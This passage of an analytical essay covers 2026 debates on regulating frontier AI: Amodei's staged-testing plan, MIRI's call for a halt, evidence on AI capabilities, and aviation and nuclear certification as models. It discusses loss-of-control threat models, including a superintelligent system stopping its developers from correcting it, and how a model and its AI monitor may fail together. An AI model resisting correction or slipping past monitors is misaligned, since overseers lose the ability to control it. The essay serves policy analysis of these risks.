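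Release is still the right point to check for misuse by customers, and for open-weight models it is the last chance to check anything. Before training begins, though, there is no model to examine, so a regulator would have to judge from smaller models and forecasts. That makes it easier to approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one by mistake.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Amodei moved towards earlier checks during the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to greet another tree. His proposals at that point were fairly close to Russell's. The Decoder reports that he wanted mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the aviation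 regulator can with an aircraft.

In September he added that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed an outline for legislation with five parts, which Parekh sets out:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
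- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block internal training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the company with an employee's access, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

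The plan's main advantage over a check at release is that it covers the period when a company might lose control of a model it hasn't released. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Parekh thinks this is the first proposal of its kind from the head of a leading AI company.

The wait delays the new model's successor by less than the wait's full length, because researchers can keep working with the old model in the meantime. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *d* days delays the successor by *d*(1 − 1/*s*) days, provided that building the successor would take longer than the wait.

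| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows progress little while each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and more as the feedback between better models and faster research grows stronger. When each generation helps build the next, a 90-day wait also limits developers to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

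Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, which would allow 26 successive models a year. That is barely a limit in the situation Amodei fears. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Anthropic's wait exempts work on safety and security. That exemption may be hard to police, because a company in a hurry could describe much of its research as safety work. Training from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots usable.

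Anthropic has made some real sacrifices. It put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, although it says no incident prompted this. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, according to Parekh. Six weeks is a long delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

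Anthropic can still reverse these choices, and Amodei says that only a law can make every company comply. OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, published a proposal on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, there was a voluntary agreement at the White House but no new law.

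Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely and wants stricter measures, objects more fundamentally that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks "very small" but doesn't really argue for it. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, though he admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think drawing rivals toward it is worth speeding up the field.

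Amodei replies that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't give a number for "very small". Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year may be impossible to verify, but it at least gives regulators a threshold for refusing approval.

### Calls for a halt

MIRI thinks that approval can't work for superintelligence, no matter how early inspections begin. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems without choosing in detail what goals the systems will end up with. They can find and correct mistakes while a system is weaker than they are, but a far more capable system could stop them. Safe tests are therefore possible only on weaker systems, and failing the first real test of a superintelligence would be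 disastrous.

A regulator would also have to be right every time. If each approval carried a 1 per cent chance of letting through a system nobody could control, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 approvals would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Better testing would lower that 1 per cent risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe anyone knows how to lower it far enough.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Countries would keep large groups of AI chips in declared places where inspectors could monitor them.

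The agreement's main weakness is that it would have to hold almost everywhere, possibly for decades, while methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, in ten years a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes about 10^27 today. The draft therefore also restricts some research. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but would find it much harder to detect a few people working out a better training method.

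Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, the benefits of AI, and his belief that it can be developed safely. MIRI can answer the point about rival states much as Russell does, by arguing that a government that expects superintelligence to kill its own citizens has no reason to want it first. MIRI and Amodei disagree more deeply about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, and a treaty wouldn't settle that.

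Russell has supported a conditional halt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It is almost certainly the letter with 800 signatories that one of his interviewers dated to December. The signatories called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. These are the two conditions Russell gave Handelsblatt for AGI.

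In a comment published with the statement, Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because the signatories say what would end the prohibition. But they do call it a "prohibition", and it applies to development, so they are asking for more than his rule about release would require.

The statement is only a sentence long and doesn't explain how to enforce the prohibition. A company may not know before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent, so a law would need to be based on something officials can measure in advance. Computing power is the obvious choice, though any limit would be partly a guess about where the danger begins.

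## Whether AGI still needs breakthroughs: the evidence of 2026

In the ten months after Russell spoke, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, especially at tasks whose results a computer can check. It also kept failing at ordinary office work and at some questions that people find easy. Both sides can therefore cite results that support their view, and how much each result proves depends on how researchers got it.

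### How long a task AI can finish

METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the set of about 230 tasks it was using in March. Each model typically tried each task eight times, and each attempt was scored as a pass or a fail. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

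The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been doubling more slowly, roughly every seven months up to 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study.

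A model with a 27-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task of that length, so a company can't hand over three days' work and expect to get it back finished. If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, the model would have odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on tasks of just under seven hours. For 99 per cent reliability, the tasks would have to be about 16 minutes long.

The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

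Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI models as half-hour ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the early gains on METR's curve look less impressive, but not the recent ones, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above half an hour.

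It is hard to say how much of the growth came after February. METR estimated 14.5 hours for the leading model of early 2026, with a range from six hours to nearly 98, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. A rise from 14.5 to 27 hours in nine months would be less than one doubling. But METR changed its tasks in between, and the old set had too few long tasks to measure such a model well. Even after the revision in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more.

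### The Riemann hypothesis and 3SUM

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and the hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the important points lie on the line, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

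On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, and it passed. Expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis.

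The proof would especially challenge Russell's view if it contains a major new concept, because he thinks machines can't yet build up concepts and theories cumulatively. Tao told Patel in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody can yet say whether Claude found either, or whether it combined known techniques on a scale no person could manage. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

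A comparison with an earlier proof may help settle this. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft months before, which Williams says he wrote without AI. They are still working through it. If it holds up, they can see whether Claude's proof relies on similar ideas.

An October result is better evidence of originality, because people have understood it. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. A related problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the usual method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Computer scientists had assumed for decades that nobody could lower either exponent, and they had built many results on that assumption.

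*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves the assumption by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. The practical saving is negligible. On a list of a billion numbers, the exponent of 1.9992 cuts the work by less than 2 per cent. But specialists had looked for such a method without finding one, so it is hard to argue that the model only repeated what it had read.

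Both results come from fields where a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. Russell's opponents and defenders agree that training by reward works best on such problems. Williams raises the possibility that a model can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this some support in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

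### Returns from training

Russell said in February that companies turned to reasoning models because larger language models were giving diminishing returns. OpenAI has since published evidence against this. It tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It tested each model before the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

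*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the average error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to the end of 2025. Since February 2026, the month of Russell's podcast, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI calculates the error in the usual way, as the average of −ln *p*, then *p*, the probability that a typical model gives to the correct next word, used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

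So the basic method is still producing improvements. But the figures don't separate the effect of more computing power from the effects of better data or a new way of training. If OpenAI did find a new way of training, Russell could count it as one of the breakthroughs he said were missing. The test also covers only coding, where OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to improve.

METR found similar evidence at Anthropic. In October 2026 it concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions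 because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Work that needs judgement

METR also gave models some tasks without clear answers. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This failure matters for the theory that AI will soon take over AI research, because designing a good test requires deciding what is worth finding out. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

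*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to review its drafts wouldn't reliably have helped.

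Epoch's test is limited because one small organisation supplied the tasks and set the standard, and its staff may favour the way they already work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Even so, Epoch's work consists of reading, calculating and writing at a computer, which language models should be good at. A system that can't yet do this work to an employee's standard is well short of Russell's definition of AGI, and it isn't clearly AGI under OpenAI's charter either.

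OpenAI's own records look similar. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. In November the company published more detail in a second report with the same main title. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

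If agents complete slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on this work is perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap at 80 per cent reliability. Extrapolating from METR's data gives September's best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at that level. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon supported by OpenAI's records and 177 times that supported by Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and nine minutes.

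Part of that gap may come from bad tasks, as critics have suggested to Naam. Some staff requests are probably impossible or too vague to carry out. If 15 per cent of them are, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the measured horizon would then be a quarter of what it should be. This still leaves most of the 133-fold gap unexplained. Naam is right that results on tidy test problems exaggerate what agents can do in an office, though his figures don't include Anthropic, which may be ahead.

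### Questions that people find easy

In November, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested something much more basic. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), they collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong, and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

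The fall from about 97 per cent to 86 shows that most of the models' mistakes are random. If a model always failed the same few questions and passed the others, repeating them would not lower its score. A model that errs at random 3 per cent of the time would get five tries in a row right about 86 per cent of the time. Such errors look more like unreliability than a missing ability, and scaling has been good at reducing unreliability.

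Vision is a better candidate for something current models lack. It accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. LeCun, who thinks language models can't learn how the physical world works, could fairly cite this. But the models scored 96 to 98 per cent, which is high for questions chosen partly because models had failed them, and the mistakes don't show whether fixing them would take a new idea or more images.

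### Learning from a few examples

Russell's complaint that machines need billions of examples where a person needs four or five is the part of his case most weakened by the evidence of 2026. ARC Prize's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. ARC Prize also counts the moves, so a system that learns by extensive trial and error does badly even if it eventually wins.

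GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Astra needed fewer moves than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, according to a statement by Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize in OpenAI's launch post. OpenAI changed two settings for the test, and says the changes match real use better and don't target ARC-AGI-3.

On these games, a machine now learns from about as little experience as a person does. Russell could answer that Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read, and that the games are simple compared with a new job. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether the ability carries over to a laboratory or a law firm. It does rule out the stronger view that a trained network must see enormous numbers of examples of anything new before it can cope with it.

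### Whether programmers work faster

Russell expects investors to leave because present technology won't earn back its cost. To earn it back, AI has to make people more productive, and programmers were among the first to use it heavily.

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The trial was good evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them, but the models the developers used had time horizons of an hour or less.

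METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though in both groups the margin of error included no gain. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most with those. METR then looked for other ways to measure productivity, such as the automated analysis of agents' transcripts that it mentions in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

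The 19 per cent slowdown is no longer good evidence about current tools. But a developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't prove a large gain either, since the developers studied in 2025 liked using it even while it slowed them down. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast suggests that the gain inside AI companies is now substantial, but there is less evidence of gains in other trades.

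### Whether the money comes back

Anthropic's accounts are the best recent check on Russell's financial forecast. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 per cent of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of the business.

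Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold with the company close to break-even, which is strong evidence that its technology is useful. But the company has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue grew by 47 per cent that quarter, down from 144 per cent the quarter before. If it keeps growing by 47 per cent a quarter for another year, the same commitments will equal less than three years of revenue. If growth stops, Anthropic can't pay for them.

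Russell is still right that the industry's profits are far below the $300 billion a year needed for a 10 per cent return on the $3 trillion he cites. But investors haven't pulled out. In November they bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. That could happen in a bubble as easily as in a lasting boom, so it doesn't refute him. The revenue is a bigger problem for his forecast, because the two outcomes he puts at 25 and 75 per cent don't include a company that covers its costs by improving present methods.

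### What Russell has said since

In a podcast that Noema reported in July, Russell said that large reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits". This goes further than his remark in Munich that these models combine language models with classical algorithms. If so, his February objection that circuits express less than programs no longer applies to them, and his argument that AGI needs breakthroughs must depend on what they can learn.

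He also sounded more worried. He described a "loss-of-control transition", after which people would no longer have a say in what happens. He also described an earlier point, when the time left before that transition becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem, and said that most people he talks to believe this point has already passed. Nathan Gardels, who wrote the article, paraphrases Russell as saying that AI has now crossed the feared threshold itself, but in the quotes Russell describes the loss of control as still to come.

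Russell has changed his view of what reasoning models can do in principle, but he hasn't withdrawn his claim that AGI needs new ideas. This doesn't mean he now thinks AGI is close. He gave no date for it, and a system could escape control without matching people at everything, since breaking into computers doesn't require being able to raise a child. He raised the subject of control again in November at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in Delhi, asking who stays in charge as AI agents gain autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026).

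### Whether the breakthroughs have already happened

Someone could defend Russell by arguing that reasoning models, the use of software tools and long-running agents were themselves breakthroughs. The case is strongest for reasoning models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The best public models reach 27 hours when they can write as much as they like. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the written steps seem to lengthen the horizon by a factor of several dozen.

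Writing steps down also turns a circuit into a program, which is what Russell said was missing. It is hard to deny that this is a breakthrough, but the ingredients were old. Researchers had trained systems by reward for decades, and they knew by 2022 that language models do better when they write out their working. The companies combined the two methods and used a great deal of computing power, which Amodei would call scaling.

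Tool use and long-running agents are weaker candidates for breakthroughs. Developers connected models to tools that already existed, and agents mostly became useful because each step became more reliable, as Wiblin found when he looked back at the end of 2025. These advances came before February 2026, and Russell knew about them when he said that AGI still needed breakthroughs, so they can't be the ones he meant.

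The test of Astra without written steps also bears on Russell's view of circuits. When Astra answers at once, it is close to the fixed network he describes, and it can now handle tasks that take a person about half an hour. The researchers had forecast that by 2028 models working this way could handle tasks that take a person more than seven minutes. Circuits may be the wrong tool in the long run, but they are improving much faster than expected.

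In 2020, Russell didn't expect AI to hit a wall until around 2030, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't by itself show that his prediction was wrong.

### What would settle it

Russell's claim is hard to test because he hasn't said which ideas are missing. If AGI arrives, he can describe almost any change since February as one of them. His opponents' view is also hard to test, since they can answer any failure by asking for ten times more computing power.

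Test scores alone won't settle whether AGI still needs breakthroughs. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no good scale, meaning one on which each extra point represents the same amount of improvement. Astra scored 98 per cent on a test of very hard mathematics, while the best model scored 12 per cent on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test of expert work in fields such as law and chip design. Both scores depend on how hard the designers made the questions, so neither shows how far AI is from AGI.

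The claim can be tested if both sides agree on what counted as present methods when Russell spoke: transformers, training on large datasets, training with human feedback and verifiable rewards, and the use of tools and written notes. Larger versions and better tuning of these methods would count as scaling, and anything else would count as new.

| Possible result | What it would mean for Russell's claim |
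|---|---|
| A system built with the methods of February 2026 equals people in every dimension | He was wrong |
| Such a system learns most desk jobs from about as much instruction as a new employee gets | Strong evidence against him |
| Training error keeps falling, but performance on judgement and vision stays flat for several years | Strong evidence for him |
| A company reaches AGI with a new method, and models of the same size without that method fall far short | He was right |
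| A company reaches AGI and doesn't disclose how | Nobody outside the company could tell |

The last row describes a real possibility, because the companies publish less about their methods than they used to. A company could settle this by training two models with equal computing power, one with its newest methods and one with those of February 2026, and publishing the difference. The experiment would be expensive, and the company would have to tell its rivals which of its ideas work.

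Waiting will settle less than people expect. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the views of Christiano, who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year, and Ord, whose forecast works out at about 6 per cent a year. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, that person should put about 85 per cent on Christiano's view. If it doesn't, they should still put about 41 per cent on it, because Christiano also thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year.

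## Whether AI can be approved as reactors and airliners are

Aviation regulators also chose their best-known limit partly by guesswork. They allow a failure that would destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this figure to the British officials who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted all such faults together to cause less than one accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, one in a billion hours.

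The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft that meet it have proved acceptably safe, though it warns that the number isn't a forecast of accidents. Airlines now fly roughly 60 million hours a year, so the British total would allow about six such accidents a year, and airlines have far fewer. Russell's target of one in 100 million for extinction is also partly arbitrary, but aviation's experience suggests that a rough number can still be useful. However, the British officials based theirs on decades of accident records, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

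### How an airliner gets its certificate

A new design needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design itself. The manufacturer lists everything the aircraft has to do, such as steering, braking and keeping the cabin at pressure, and asks what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The severity of the result determines how often the failure may happen:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
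|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The manufacturer then has to show that the design meets these limits, using analysis, ground and flight tests, and experience with similar equipment. Even if the calculated rate of catastrophic failures is low enough, designers must also assume that any single part will break, however reliable, and make sure that the aircraft can still land. The FAA exempts only a few failures that no experienced engineer thinks could happen.

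Checks on airliners continue after approval. Airlines report faults, independent investigators examine crashes, and the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all.

### A small fault tree

Engineers draw a fault tree to work out how likely a catastrophe is. They put the event they want to prevent at the top and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft can steer as long as one of its two hydraulic systems works, and each system fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. Two fairly ordinary systems are therefore enough to do ten times better than the limit.

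Now suppose that the pipes of both systems run past the same wheel, and that one failure in 100 happens because a tyre bursts and cuts both. The chance of losing steering is then at least 1/100,000 × 1/100, or one in ten million. This is a thousand times worse than the first answer and a hundred times over the limit. A fault that nobody notices does similar damage to the sum:

| Assumption | Chance of losing both systems in a given hour |
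|---|---|
| Failures are independent and both systems start the hour working | 1 in 10 billion |
| One failure in 100 disables both systems | About 1 in 10 million |
| One system may have been dead, unnoticed, for up to 1,000 hours | Up to about 1 in 10 million |

This matters for AI because companies often use one model to monitor another. If a model produces something dangerous once in 1,000 requests and its monitor misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because the two models may have learned from much the same text by much the same methods, and an input that fools one may fool the other. The FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant can't show to be independent as a single failure. By that rule, a model and its monitor would count as one part until the developer proved that their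 failures were independent, and a single part isn't allowed to be the only safeguard against a catastrophe.

### Why software has no failure rate

Software errors don't fit into this arithmetic, because a program doesn't wear out. A faulty program fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise, and two copies of it fail together. The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, which may have too many states to list. It therefore lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a set of disciplined methods for writing and checking software that are stricter where an error would do more harm.

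The usual standard for airliner software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also test every condition that can change a decision the program makes. Meeting the standard doesn't establish a failure rate for the finished software.

A large language model can't meet this standard, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet a requirement, and nobody can identify the ones that make the model refuse to help a poisoner. Measuring how much of the model the tests have exercised doesn't help either, because a few thousand replies would use practically every parameter and still prove very little about the next reply.

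Regulators approve flight software largely by examining how developers built it. AI developers can document their data and training runs, but they can't explain why the resulting parameters produce the right behaviour. I think this is a more serious problem for the comparison than the lack of a failure rate.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, and added software called MCAS to push it back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In the two crashes that Russell cites, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

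The process forbids a single failure from causing a catastrophe, but it let this through because of how Boeing classed the failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement and correct it within seconds, so it classed a false activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. The process allows a single fault to cause a major failure, as long as this happens no more than once in 100,000 hours.

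Boeing later gave the software about four times as much control over the tail, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still used the old figure. Congressional investigators found that Boeing also hadn't told the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

The arithmetic was sound, but Boeing supplied the assumptions, and its employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf under a long-standing arrangement. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules and required the FAA to make applicants document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. The FAA issued guidance on this in 2024, but still doesn't consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew errors.

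Monitoring after approval was also slow. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Aviation officials can at least inspect the sensor and read the code. An AI regulator would be much less likely to spot a dangerous behaviour that a company had graded as minor.

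### How a reactor gets its licence

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both to build a reactor and to run it, though it can apply for both at once. The applicant submits a safety analysis, the NRC's staff review it, and members of the public can contest it at a hearing. A committee of outside experts also reviews safety questions.

Much of the argument rests on probabilistic risk assessment, which uses fault trees on a large scale. As the NRC explains it, analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list events that could start it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each happens. They then estimate how likely the safety systems are to fail when needed. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, that sequence damages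 the core once in a million years. A hundred such sequences would together damage the core once in 10,000 years.

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is also one in 10,000 a year, according to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. The benchmark for a large, early release of radioactive material is one in 100,000. Both stand in for the broader goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. Accidents of all kinds kill about one American in 2,000 each year, so the added risk from a reactor has to stay below about one in two million a year.

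Russell's figures for an acceptable meltdown risk, one in a million or one in ten million, are 100 to 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. He may be thinking of the newest designs, since Westinghouse calculates a risk of about one in two million for its AP1000. His extinction target is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark, so he is asking AI companies for far stronger evidence than nuclear regulators have demanded.

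The industry's record doesn't quite match the benchmark. Five power reactors have had well-known meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which makes one such meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Some of those reactors were old or badly designed, and the three at Fukushima failed together because one tsunami flooded their backup power, the same problem as with the burst tyre. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, considered whether such accidents make calculated risks unnecessary. Counting accidents is more objective, but a regulator can't learn much about a new design from five meltdowns in old reactors.

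The calculations also depend on who does them. In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that plant owners did the calculations themselves without minimum standards from the NRC, and that the results ignored the spent fuel stored beside the reactor. The industry has since written standards for these assessments, and the NRC has endorsed them. The NRC also uses engineering judgement alongside the calculated probabilities when it decides whether to license a reactor.

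### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The American government was speeding up nuclear licensing while Russell was holding it up as a model for AI. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in May, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It also requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to weigh the benefits of nuclear power alongside the dangers, and it cuts the agency's committee of outside experts to the legal minimum. The order names AI as one of the industries that need the electricity.

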